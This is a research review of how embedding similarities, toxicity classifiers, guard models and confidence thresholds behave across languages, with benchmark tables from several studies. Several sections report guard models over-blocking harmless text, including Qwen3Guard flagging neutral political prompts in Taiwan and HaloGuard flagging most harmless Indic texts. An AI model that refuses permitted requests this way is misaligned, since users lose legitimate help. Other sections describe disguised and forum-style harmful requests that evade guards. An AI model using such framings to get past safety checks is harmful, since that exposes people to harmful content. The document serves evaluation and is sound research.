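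Here $m(x)$ is the average cosine between $x$ and its $k$ neighbours, and $m(y)$ is the same for $y$. The paper uses $k = 4$. If we use only the French sentences' neighbours, the wrong pair scores 1.005 and the right one 1.33, so a threshold of 1.1 separates them.

Dividing by the neighbours' average raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 77.0 to 94.8 for English–German and from 77.9 to 91.8 for English–French on a standard test of finding translations. Subtracting the average worked nearly as well. Artetxe and Schwenk still fitted the threshold separately for each language pair. *WikiMatrix* (2019), which applied the method to 1,620 language pairs in Wikipedia, gives the difficulty of choosing one global threshold as a reason for using the method.

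Margin scoring corrects the scale around each sentence, not just the average for each language. In the French example, the raw threshold fails even though both sentences are in the same language, so a single offset for French would not have helped.

### Subtracting the language

Libovický and colleagues tried a simpler correction. They assumed that a sentence's vector is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its language, with the language part about the same in every sentence. Averaging over many sentences in language $L$ should blur the meanings and leave the language part, which one can then subtract:

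$$\tilde{h} = h - \mu_L, \qquad \mu_L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

Centring each language's vectors requires no labels or translations, but it does require knowing which language each text is in. In a test of finding translations among 3,000 sentences in each of six languages, centring raised XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy from 88.3% to 92.3%. A linear map from each language's vectors to the English ones, fitted on 500 to 3,000 translated pairs, reached 99.6%. The errors that remained after centring were therefore largely systematic too, but a constant offset couldn't correct them. After centring, a classifier could still identify the language of 85% of sentences.

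For a classifier with one linear layer, centring amounts to a per-language threshold:

$$w \cdot (h - \mu_L) + b > \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w \cdot h + b > \tau + w \cdot \mu_L$$

Subtracting each language's mean embedding would adjust its threshold without any harm labels, but the mean also reflects what people wrote about. Suppose harmful texts score 3 logits above harmless ones on average, and 5% of the English sample is harmful, compared with 30% of the sample in another language. The average logits then differ by 0.75 even if the embeddings match perfectly. Centring would remove that difference and make the classifier too lenient in the language with more harmful text.

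Translated pairs avoid this, because the content is the same on both sides. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, averaged the difference between each translation's vector and its original's over 533,000 machine-translated passages:

$$V_L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i^{L} - z_i^{\text{en}}\right)$$

Here $z$ stands for a passage's embedding, not a logit. One correction subtracts some or all of the offset $V_L$ from every document in language $L$ before a mixed collection is searched with English queries. Without it, the popular model multilingual-e5-large tended to rank irrelevant English documents above relevant ones in other languages. Subtracting the offset raised the model's average search quality (nDCG@20, on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.633 to 0.737. With Chinese queries on one benchmark, the score rose from 0.321 to 0.825. For bge-m3, the English average rose only from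 0.715 to 0.717.

A language offset can therefore be large in one current model and nearly absent in another, at least for search. Subtracting the full offset worked best for five of the six models, but subtracting only 60% of it worked best for multilingual-e5-large.

None of these corrections was designed to detect small differences in meaning. Libovický and colleagues also tested whether the cosine similarity between an English sentence and its machine translation into German correlated with translation quality. With centred XLM-RoBERTa vectors, the correlation was 0.001, and the fitted linear map raised it only to 0.19. Whether a text is harmful can depend on similarly small differences. For example, a threat and a report of the same threat share most of their words and may have very similar vectors.

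### A threshold tuned on Hebrew

Cosines can also differ in range between languages. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared the reasoning that six language models wrote out in seven languages. For each pair of languages they estimated a floor, the average cosine between unrelated sentences, and a ceiling, the 90th percentile of the cosine between sentences and their translations. They then rescaled every cosine $c$:

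$$\tilde{c} = \frac{c - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. Apart from ties at those ends, the rescaling never changes the order of two items within a language pair, so a test of ranking can't reveal that it was needed. It also fixes only the two ends. Sun and colleagues caution that a rescaled 0.5 need not mean the same in every pair. In their own study the effect was small. When they applied common cut-offs to all 21 language pairs together, rescaling changed their main statistic by at most 1.5 percentage points.

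Despite this history, researchers still reuse cosine thresholds across languages. Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, trained models to write questions about who did what in a sentence. They counted a question as correct if its cosine similarity with a reference question was at least 0.78. They chose this threshold using Hebrew questions that people had judged, where it gave a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.70. They then used it for Russian and French too, stating their assumption that cosines are comparable across languages.

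Suppose unrelated questions averaged 0.2 in Hebrew and good paraphrases reached 0.9. A threshold of 0.78 would be 83% of the way from the first score to the second. If the same two French scores were 0.4 and 0.95, the threshold would be 69% of the way between them, and French questions would pass it more easily.

Davidov and colleagues tested other thresholds, from 0.70 to 0.90, and the lead of their trained models over GPT-4o hardly changed in any of the three languages. This supports their main claim well, because the competing models are scored with the same threshold in the same language, but it doesn't help in comparing languages. Their best models had an F1 of 51.7 in Hebrew, 57.2 in French and 58.1 in Russian, and part of that gap could come from the threshold. This is a bigger problem for a moderation system than for their study, because the system blocks a text based on its score,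 not on a comparison between two models.

Replacing the embedding model can cause the same problem even within one language. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark of matching idioms, compares two encoders on 18,785 pairs. Their rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.784, but they kept very different numbers of pairs at the same threshold. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, found that each of six models produces cosines in its own narrow range, and proposes fitting a rising curve from each model's cosines to human ratings. A per-language threshold therefore applies to only one version of one encoder and needs to be refitted after an upgrade.

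### A direction for harm in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) provide evidence on harm itself in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They studied the internal vectors of three chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 23 languages. The languages fall into three tiers by share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten languages have more than 1% each, seven have between 0.1% and 1%, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) have less than 0.1% each. Every language has the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, translated from English by Google Translate.

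For each prompt $x$, they took the vector $h_k(x)$ at the prompt's last token in a middle layer $k$ of the model. They averaged these vectors over harmful prompts ($\mu_H$) and over harmless ones ($\mu_N$) and took the direction from one average to the other:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h_k(x) \cdot v$$

The harm score $s(x)$ measures how far a prompt lies along that direction. To test whether the direction carries over to other languages, they computed $v$ from only the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23.

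The scores still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones well, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the weakest low-resource results. But in all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in the low-resource languages, so a threshold fitted on the high-resource languages missed more harmful prompts there. Lowering the threshold would fully correct this only if the scores of harmless prompts fell by as much.

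These AUROCs are probably higher than a moderation team would see. The harmful prompts come from collections of attacks and the harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions, so few harmless prompts look dangerous. Machine translation may also carry English phrasing into the other languages, making the translated prompts easier to match to the English ones.

Aziz and colleagues next kept the harm direction from high-resource languages and refitted only the threshold, choosing the one with the best F1 on a few labelled prompts in the target language. Using just one or two examples of each class often raised F1 on the test prompts. Qwen and Llama had more room to improve because the thresholds carried over from high-resource languages had been especially poor for them. Computing a new direction from the same few examples usually worked worse than changing only the threshold.

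They also built a classifier that replaces the single direction with ten, again taken from the high-resource languages, and fits a logistic regression on them. In the low-resource languages, its F1 averaged over budgets from 0 to 64 examples per class was 0.90 for Gemma, 0.82 for Qwen and 0.72 for Llama. The Llama average is barely better than the F1 of 0.70 from flagging everything, which gives 53% precision and 100% recall on the 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

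Prompts that native speakers had written or edited gave a similar ordering. IndoSafety is a set of harmful prompts in two forms of Indonesian and three regional languages. On this set, the best classifiers with one example per class had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 for Gemma, 0.89 for Qwen and 0.71 for Llama (guessing gives 0.5). Most of the remaining errors involved privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. These requests contain fewer openly dangerous words than questions about weapons, and a single threshold worked less well for them. The harmless prompts still came from the translated set, so this is a better test of recall than of false positives.

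Aziz and colleagues tested whether labelled examples from one low-resource language also help classify text in the others. They used the ten-direction classifier, adding examples from one language and measuring F1 in the rest.

| Model | F1 in the language that supplied the examples | F1 in the other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama | 0.804 | 0.628 |

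For Gemma, the added examples worked almost equally well whichever language they came from. For Llama, examples from another language gave an F1 below 0.70, the score for flagging every prompt. The added examples changed the classifier's weights as well as its threshold, so the table doesn't isolate the threshold's effect, but it does show that the effect of using examples from another language depends on the model.

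Transfer was not reliably better between related languages. Swahili and Yoruba both belong to the Niger-Congo family, but transfer between them varied a lot from model to model. With Gemma, Swahili reached an F1 of 0.97 or 0.98 with examples from nearly any of the six languages. Burmese stayed weak on Llama with examples from most of them.

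## How do toxicity classifiers and guard models err outside English?

Outside English, some classifiers flag too much harmless text and others miss too much harmful text. Perspective gave German texts much higher scores than their English translations, so a shared threshold would remove far more text in German. Most of the guard models tested in 2025 and 2026 missed harmful text instead, but HaloGuard flags more than two thirds of harmless texts in Indic languages, and Qwen3Guard blocks ordinary political requests in Taiwan. A new threshold would help in some of these cases, but many papers report only F1, which doesn't show which ones.

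### Perspective's scores for German

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) ran Perspective on three collections of text. The first was a random sample of 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, posted between 2018 and 2021. The median toxicity score was 0.075 for tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 0.023 for those from the other countries. The second was another 2.7 million tweets, about COVID-19 vaccines, with a median score of 0.132 in German and 0.026 in Italian. The third contained summaries of about 12,000 Wikipedia pages that exist in both German and English. The German summaries also scored higher than the English ones, even though insults should be rare in an encyclopedia.

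German tweets seem to score higher because of the language itself, rather than because German speakers are ruder on Twitter. When Nogara and colleagues machine-translated the German vaccine tweets into English and scored them again, the median fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Translation software can lose insults, which would lower the English scores, but Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English. When the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher.

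They then simulated moderation on 10,000 of the German tweets, removing every text above a threshold, first by its German score and then by the score of its English translation. Across thresholds, using the German scores removed a median of about 430% more tweets, or roughly five for every one removed using the translation scores. At 0.7, the threshold that Perspective recommended, it removed about ten times as many, so at least nine in ten of those tweets would have stayed up in English. Nobody labelled the tweets for toxicity, so the study gives no false positive rate.

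A per-language threshold would be an easy remedy if Perspective had added the same amount to the logit of every German text. The medians of 0.132 and 0.012 are 2.5 logits apart, so an English threshold of 0.7 would become 0.97 in German. But more than 10% of the German scores also fell on a handful of values, identical to eight decimal places, whereas the scores in other languages followed a smooth curve.

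The cause of these spikes is unknown. Umlauts don't explain them, because the spikes also appeared in German tweets without umlauts and were absent from Swedish tweets. Nogara and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the repeated scores, and neither did better than chance.

No threshold can separate texts that have the same score. If an insult and a harmless sentence both score 0.41, any threshold flags both or neither, and a recalibration curve gives both the same new score. Spikes, where many texts share one score, also make a threshold unstable. If 2% of German tweets share a score, moving the threshold just past it flags or unflags all of them at once. That 2% is many times the share of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found hateful in most languages.

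Nogara and colleagues found that the gap between a tweet's German and English scores grew with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9. This is another reason to doubt a constant offset, but it is weaker evidence than the spikes. The gap is the German score minus an English score that is usually close to zero, so much of the correlation follows from how the gap is calculated.

They collected their last scores in December 2023, and later versions of Perspective may have treated German differently. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, but its scores will continue to influence other classifiers. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) built a guard model for Taiwan. They used Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service to choose which texts annotators would read, and took their harmless examples from texts with low scores. Any error in Perspective's Chinese scores may therefore have affected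 the guard model's training data, even though the model doesn't use Perspective itself.

### Hate speech detection from one language to another

An inflated score is one way for a classifier to fail in a new language. Another is that it never learned what hate looks like there. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, measured how well training in one language prepares a classifier for another. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a hate speech dataset in one language, tested it on datasets in 14 languages, and repeated this for each of the 14. Their measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for all other texts. These are some of the 196 results:

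| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 after training on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 |
| Arabic | Persian | 80 | 80 |
| Urdu | Bengali | 79 | 79 |
| Indonesian | Malay | 78 | 78 |
| English | French | 78 | 94 |
| English | German | 69 | 90 |
| Persian | Arabic | 63 | 91 |
| Bengali | German | 42 | 90 |
| Chinese | Spanish | 42 | 90 |

In the first four rows, training on another language worked as well as training on the language itself. English was a weaker substitute, even for French and German. Models trained on Arabic did much better on Persian than models trained on Persian did on Arabic. The Persian dataset has only about 1,000 hateful training examples, compared with 4,500 in the Arabic one, which may explain much of the difference.

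Classifiers tended to transfer better between similar languages. Across all pairs, macro-F1 had a correlation of 0.46 with a measure of linguistic similarity and 0.35 with how far the two datasets overlapped in time. But some distant pairs did well. Training on Indonesian, for example, gave a macro-F1 of 79 on Persian, which belongs to a different language family.

Bokaei and colleagues read examples of the errors to look for other explanations. Models usually detected open slurs and threats in languages they weren't trained on, even distant ones. A model trained on Persian recognised a French post that combined a death wish with a racial insult. Models often missed hate that relied on sarcasm or history. A model trained on Spanish caught crude insults aimed at feminists in Chinese, but missed a remark that blamed the Yang family for ruining a Tang emperor's reputation, an allusion that people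 use to disparage women. Training on Korean worked better for such cases. A model trained on Urdu, whose dataset is full of explicit slurs, missed Bengali sarcasm that depended on social context.

These examples suggest that a lower threshold would recover only part of the missed hate. If a classifier misses an allusion, it will probably score the text like a harmless remark about history, and a threshold low enough to flag the hateful text would also flag the harmless remark. Bokaei and colleagues offer the cultural explanation only as a hypothesis, since it rests on reading selected examples. The 14 datasets also come from different platforms and years and use somewhat different definitions of hate, so some failures may reflect the labels rather than the language.

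Training on all 14 languages together didn't solve the problem. Macro-F1 rose from 96 to 98 in English but fell from 80 to 64 in Persian and from 78 to 62 in Malay. Training on Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian, which had transferred well to one another, raised Persian macro-F1 to 83. A model trained on only the other three languages also reached 83 in Persian. Two smaller Gemma models also generally scored lower in Persian after training on all 14 languages and higher after training on the group of four.

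### What F1 leaves open

The score of 42 for a model trained on Bengali and tested on German could mean two very different things. The German test set has 502 hateful posts and 501 others, so flipping a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 50. A score of 42 suggests that the model gives nearly every post the same label. Two made-up classifiers would both get this score:

| Classifier | Hateful posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 at the best threshold |
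|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every post correctly, but the threshold is too high | 40 of 502 | 0 of 501 | 42 | 100 |
| Ranks posts poorly | 45 of 502 | 15 of 501 | 42 | about 61 |

A lower threshold would completely fix the first classifier. The second would still do badly and need retraining. (The 61 assumes normally distributed scores.) F1 combines the two error rates at one threshold, so it can't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't reliably show the direction of the errors, because missing harm and flagging too much both lower it.

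The same uncertainty affects much of the evidence on guard models. Wang and Li list F1 by language on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts. WildGuard scored 93.9 in English, 53.1 in Japanese and 17.3 in Arabic. An F1 of 17.3 could mean that it caught about 9.5% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms, which would fit a guard trained mainly on English. But F1 alone doesn't show whether the harmful Arabic prompts it missed scored just below the threshold or in the same range as the harmless ones.

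F1 can also vary between studies of the same model. Llama Guard 3 8B averages 46.6 on RTP-LX in Wang and Li's list but scores 64 on the same benchmark in *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The two teams may have used different languages or different cut-offs for what counts as toxic.

Qwen3Guard labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator chooses between two modes. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, like a low threshold, and loose mode counts them as safe, like a high one. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the average F1 uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. An operator has to choose a mode before knowing the correct labels, and could score below that average with either one.

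Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained CREST, a small guard model, on 13 languages to cover 100. The larger version's average F1 ranged from 82.6 to 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages, compared with 86.3 in English, on test sets that were machine-translated outside English. These averages are weaker evidence for a shared threshold than they seem, because the test sets provide little information about false positives. Two of the six, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them. A third, JBB-Behaviors, comes from a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Flagging everything in the full benchmark would give an F1 of 66.7, and the smaller version of CREST scored 62.4 in Thai, 66.4 in Hausa and 67.0 in Pashto.

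In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer from F1 that their guard's threshold is calibrated. Its F1 scores for prompts and responses, averaged over 11 languages, differ by less than 0.005, and they take this as a sign that it doesn't over-block. But a threshold that was too low for both prompts and responses would produce the same small difference.

They also tested the guard on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal over-blocking, and report that it refused none of the safe prompts and 58.57% of the unsafe ones. These rates are doubtful because, together with the overall accuracy (58.67%) and refusal rate (58.44%), they match a set of 450 prompts in which only one counted as safe. XSTest normally has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the guard refused 263 of those 450 prompts (58.44%), at least 63 of the refused prompts were safe, so its false positive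 rate was at least 25%.

### Guard models with both error rates

Recall and the false positive rate are more informative, and two studies report both for several guards. Chu and colleagues used 665 Taiwanese prompts and forum questions, 133 of them harmful. Zhao and colleagues wrote rules based on AI laws and guidelines from 13 countries and regions, then generated requests that break or comply with them. Their test covers 13 language settings, including English, Arabic, Korean and Turkish, and the figures below pool all 13.

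Each request has a plain and a disguised version. Disguised harmful requests sound like professional or official enquiries, and disguised harmless ones mention dangerous subjects for a legitimate purpose. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate.

| Guard model | Taiwanese prompts | 13 language settings, plain | 13 language settings, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 56%, 2.6% | 34%, 3% | 3%, 1% |
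| Qwen3Guard 8B | strict mode: false positives 3.9% | 44%, 6% | 4%, 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | not tested | 67%, 22% | 21%, 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | false positives 7.0% | 94%, 27% | 72%, 0% |
| TWGuard | 94%, 0.2% | not tested | not tested |
| BabelGuard 7B | not tested | 99%, 6% | 97%, 19% |

Llama Guard mainly misses harm in all three tests. PolyGuard both misses harm and over-blocks on plain requests, and it mostly misses harm in disguised ones, even though its developers trained it on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages (*PolyGuard*, 2025). BabelGuard, which Zhao and colleagues built themselves, leans towards over-blocking disguised requests.

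Qwen3Guard's errors depend on the subject. In the 13-language test, it missed most harmful requests. In the Taiwan test, strict mode had high recall but wrongly flagged 21 of the 532 harmless prompts, about three times as many as loose mode. Of those 21, 18 were about politics, including one that asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. A higher threshold for Chinese would let more of these harmless prompts through, but it would also let through more harmful texts on every other subject. Even a per-language threshold may be too broad, because people in other Mandarin-speaking places treat such topics differently.

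Llama Guard's misses in Taiwan have a different cause. About 69% of the 58 harmful prompts it missed used a rhetorical question format from Taiwanese internet forums that looks like idle curiosity but is often used to insult people. One was a question about how many more years it would take for gay people to die out now that they could marry. Another used a vulgar Taiwanese Hokkien word for sex, written with Chinese characters chosen for their sound.

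Both tests favour the guards that their authors built. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned TWGuard from Llama Guard on texts from the same pool as the test prompts. The services that filtered the data had given the harmless prompts low scores, so all the guards would probably make more false positives on ordinary traffic. Zhao and colleagues trained BabelGuard on data produced by the same process as their test, and gave the 7B version the relevant rule with each request. Of the other guards, only gpt-oss-safeguard received the rule. Some of the rules set out duties for AI developers, and a general guard might not treat breaking them as harm. Low recall on this test therefore partly reflects a different definition of harm.

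Even with those limits, the two rates can distinguish a weaker ability to recognise harm from a badly placed threshold, which F1 alone cannot. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 0.71 on plain requests to 0.34 on disguised ones, but $d'$, the distance between the harmful and harmless means in standard deviations, was about 1.2 in both cases. The threshold's position relative to those means, $c$, rose from 0.2 to 1.4. The disguised wording seems to have lowered the scores of harmful and harmless requests alike, so a lower threshold could restore roughly the original error rates.

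For Llama Guard, $d'$ fell from about 1.5 to 0.4, and changing the threshold would not make up for that. These estimates are rough because the smallest rates are rounded and the scores may have shifted differently in each language. Checking whether the same thing happens between English and Turkish, for example, would require both error rates for each language.

### Measures that don't depend on the threshold

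Chu and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC, which is the average precision over all levels of recall. Like AUROC, it measures how well a guard ranks texts, but it also depends on prevalence, the share of texts that are harmful. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, which is 0.2 on the Taiwanese test.

Llama Guard's AUPRC there was 0.654, and TWGuard's was 0.970. At its normal threshold, Llama Guard had 56% recall and 84% precision. If its precision was between 84% and 100% up to that point, it must average only about 21% to 41% over the remaining range of recall to give an AUPRC of 0.654. If the threshold were lowered to catch the other harmful prompts, most of the prompts flagged would therefore be harmless. The main fault here is in the model rather than the threshold, and fine-tuning on local text was the right remedy.

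*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) uses AUPRC to compare guards in English and in Southeast Asian languages such as Thai, Burmese and Tamil. The general prompts below are an English test set and its machine translations, and the cultural prompts come from a benchmark about local customs and sensitivities.

| Guard model | General, English | General, Southeast Asian | Cultural, English | Cultural, Southeast Asian |
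|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.8 | 81.8 | 55.4 | 44.1 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 97.3 | 80.8 | 49.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.5 | 94.4 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 98.6 | 94.3 | 52.2 | 55.7 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 98.9 | 96.9 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

On the general prompts, every guard ranked texts less well in Southeast Asian languages than in English. PolyGuard dropped 16.5 points, but SEA-Guard, which Tasawong and colleagues trained on synthetic examples about the region, dropped only 2.0. A separate threshold for each language might work well for SEA-Guard or Qwen3Guard, but PolyGuard would still make more errors than in English.

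Even in English, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 35 points lower on the cultural prompts than on the general prompts, and it fell another 11 points in the regional languages. Some of the first drop could be due to a smaller share of harmful prompts in the cultural set, since AUPRC depends on that share. But the results suggest that unfamiliar subject matter can hurt performance more than an unfamiliar language.

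Tasawong and colleagues also compared the guards' harm scores with human ratings of severity on the cultural prompts. Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma gave overlapping scores to mild and severe content, and often scored severe content too low, so they tended to miss harm. SEA-Guard separated the levels better, but its scores for borderline prompts still overlapped with those for safe and harmful ones. An operator therefore could not reliably set a threshold to block only clearly harmful text, or one to block borderline text as well.

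## How much reliability is lost when an English threshold is reused?

Reusing an English confidence threshold reduces reliability slightly in German and a lot in Tamil or Swahili. In November 2026, Du and colleagues reported that a threshold giving 95% accuracy in English gave 93.6% in German and 90.0% in Tamil, averaged over 25 decision models. A month earlier, Yao and colleagues had found that three commercial systems escalated many more correct answers to people when the request wasn't in English. Both studies tested confidence thresholds mostly on tasks other than safety.

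### More errors among accepted answers

Du and colleagues tested 25 of the top 27 open models on the Decision Index, a leaderboard that ranks decision models on English questions. Each model answered 1,880 English questions and about 23,700 versions of them in 13 other languages. The tasks included reading comprehension, school subjects, identifying what a user wants and judging whether a request is harmful. Because the questions match across languages, a drop in accuracy can't come from harder questions, but it can come from the translation.

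Each model's threshold was the lowest at which 95% of its accepted English answers were right. The same threshold was then used in the other languages. The table gives averages over the 25 models, with changes in percentage points relative to English.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers, English threshold | Coverage at 95% accuracy, own threshold |
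|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% | 79.9% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% | 72.0% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% | 72.2% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 66.7% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 61.5% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% | 73.4% |

Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy, so many of the extra wrong answers still scored above the threshold. In English, the models' average confidence was 0.4 points above their accuracy, so most of the overconfidence appeared only in the other languages.

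Out of 1,000 English questions, the threshold accepted about 860 answers, 43 of them wrong. In Tamil it accepted 800, and 80 were wrong. An operator watching only the number of deferrals would see a small rise and could easily miss that the error rate among accepted answers had doubled.

A separate threshold for Tamil brings accuracy back to 95% but accepts only 600 answers. It sends 200 more answers to people than the English threshold does, about 50 of them wrong and 150 right. So many right answers are sent to people partly because confidence separates right from wrong answers less well in Tamil. The AUROC for this separation was 0.895 on the English questions and 0.853 on the Tamil ones, and across all 13 languages it fell from 0.889 to 0.867 on average. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's confidence with one fitted number, improved calibration but did not change any answers.

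The 25 models fall into two groups in Tamil, so the average describes none of them well. The eight built on the language model Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy, and the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer had a model in each group, and these lost 15.0 and 3.0 points respectively. But in German, Spanish and Malay, the choice of base model made almost no difference. A team that serves Tamil speakers therefore learns little from a model's English ranking or from an average over models, and has to test the model it plans to use.

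### Test items that a language model translated

About a fifth of the non-English questions were translations that Du and colleagues made with GPT-6 Astra. The models' accuracy was 0.6 points lower on these than in English, compared with 4.1 points lower on questions that people had translated or written. The two sets of questions covered different tasks and languages, so the researchers ran a cleaner comparison by giving all 25 models the same questions in English, in the benchmark's human translation and in a new translation by GPT-6 Astra.

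| Test | English | GPT-6 Astra's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, 13 languages | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| Reading comprehension, Tamil | 98.8% | 92.6% | 83.5% |
| Reading comprehension, German | 98.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Inference, 10 languages | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |
| Inference, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 86.2% | 76.8% |

Accuracy was higher on GPT-6 Astra's translations than on the human ones in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Some questions tested inference by asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the machine translations alone, the researchers would have measured an average loss of 4.1 points on these questions, instead of the 10.0 they found with the human translations. Over-confidence was also lower with the machine translations.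 On the Vietnamese inference questions, it was 2.4 points, compared with 8.2 with the human translation.

The likely reason is that a language model's translation stays close to the original English wording, which makes it easier for another language model to handle. Real users don't write translated English, so a threshold that works on translated test data may fail on their messages.

A second possible reason is that human translators make mistakes. One badly chosen word can change the right answer to an inference question, and if this happened often, the human translations would exaggerate the loss. No native speaker checked GPT-6 Astra's translations, and nobody rechecked the inference labels after translation, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which tests reasoning in 43 languages, found a much weaker effect. Two models were at least as accurate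 on machine-translated questions as on human translations, and slightly more accurate in some settings.

Not all machine translations make a test easy. On a set of prompts for guard models, losses were 4.4 to 7.5 points in the eight languages for which the benchmark came with machine translations. GPT-6 Astra translated the other five, and four of those had losses of only 0.9 to 1.9 points. The warning therefore applies mainly to tests translated by a recent, strong language model, which are also the cheapest to make today.

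### More correct answers sent to people

Yao and colleagues tested three commercial interfaces: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. Each received 1,000 requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages and had to pick what the user wanted from 59 options, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The options were always in English. The researchers wrote their analysis plan before sending any of these requests, and fixed the confidence threshold at 0.9.

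For the request "hey siri what's the time", gpt-6-luna chose the correct option in English (probability 0.98), Swahili (0.52) and Javanese (0.30). The system would answer the English speaker at once and refer the other two to a person.

To measure how common this is, the researchers looked only at requests that an interface got right in both English and the other language. The English versions cleared the threshold more often, by an average of 11.2 points on gpt-6-luna, 11.7 on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 8.6 on Perplexity Decider across the 50 other languages. English had the higher rate in every comparison on every interface. The gap was 2 or 3 points for Japanese and Russian, but it reached 37 points for Javanese on gpt-6-luna and 39 for Tamil on Microsoft-Decision-1.

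The requests were first written in English and then translated, which might have favored English. The researchers checked this with 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages and translated into English by people. The English versions still cleared the threshold 25 to 33 points more often. Machine-translating the main set of requests into English before the test removed most of the gap at 0.9, which also suggests that the language of the request caused it.

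### Why the calibration error didn't show the gap

On gpt-6-luna, coverage was up to 32 points lower in other languages than in English, but the expected calibration error hardly changed. It was 4.0% in English and between 2.2% and 5.7% in the other languages, and none of the differences from English was large enough to rule out chance.

For example, suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.50, and those answers are right 95% and 50% of the time, respectively.

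| Language | Answers at 0.95 | Answers at 0.50 | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | 400 | 77% | 0 | 60% |
| Another language | 350 | 650 | 66% | 0 | 35% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both languages, and the error rate among its accepted answers stays at 5%, but it gives high-confidence answers less often in the second language. These numbers are close to the real ones for gpt-6-luna, which had 78% accuracy and 59% coverage in English, and 66% accuracy and 36% coverage in Swahili. Coverage depends on how many answers are confident, which ECE doesn't measure.

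Lower confidence is partly justified because the answers are less accurate, but accuracy doesn't explain all of it. When Yao and colleagues recalculated coverage as if 75% of the answers were correct in every language, English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points. In Urdu, gpt-6-luna was only 2 points less accurate than in English, but 17 points less likely to accept an answer it got right in both languages.

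### Why separate thresholds left English ahead

Yao and colleagues tested whether separate thresholds for each language, such as a lower one for Swahili, would close the gap. They fitted each threshold on half of the requests, aiming for 5% errors among accepted answers, and applied it to the other half. The "other languages" columns give the average coverage of the 50 non-English languages.

| Interface | English, threshold 0.9 | Other languages, threshold 0.9 | English, own threshold | Other languages, own thresholds |
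|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 48% | 58% | 41% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 61% | 81% | 63% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 67% | 87% | 68% |

With separate thresholds, English led in coverage by 17 to 19 points, a larger lead than at 0.9. On the Microsoft and Perplexity interfaces, only 3.6% of accepted English answers were wrong at 0.9, so the English threshold could be lowered considerably before errors reached 5%. This raised English coverage by 6 to 9 points. The thresholds for the other languages could not be lowered as much, and their coverage rose by only 1 or 2 points.

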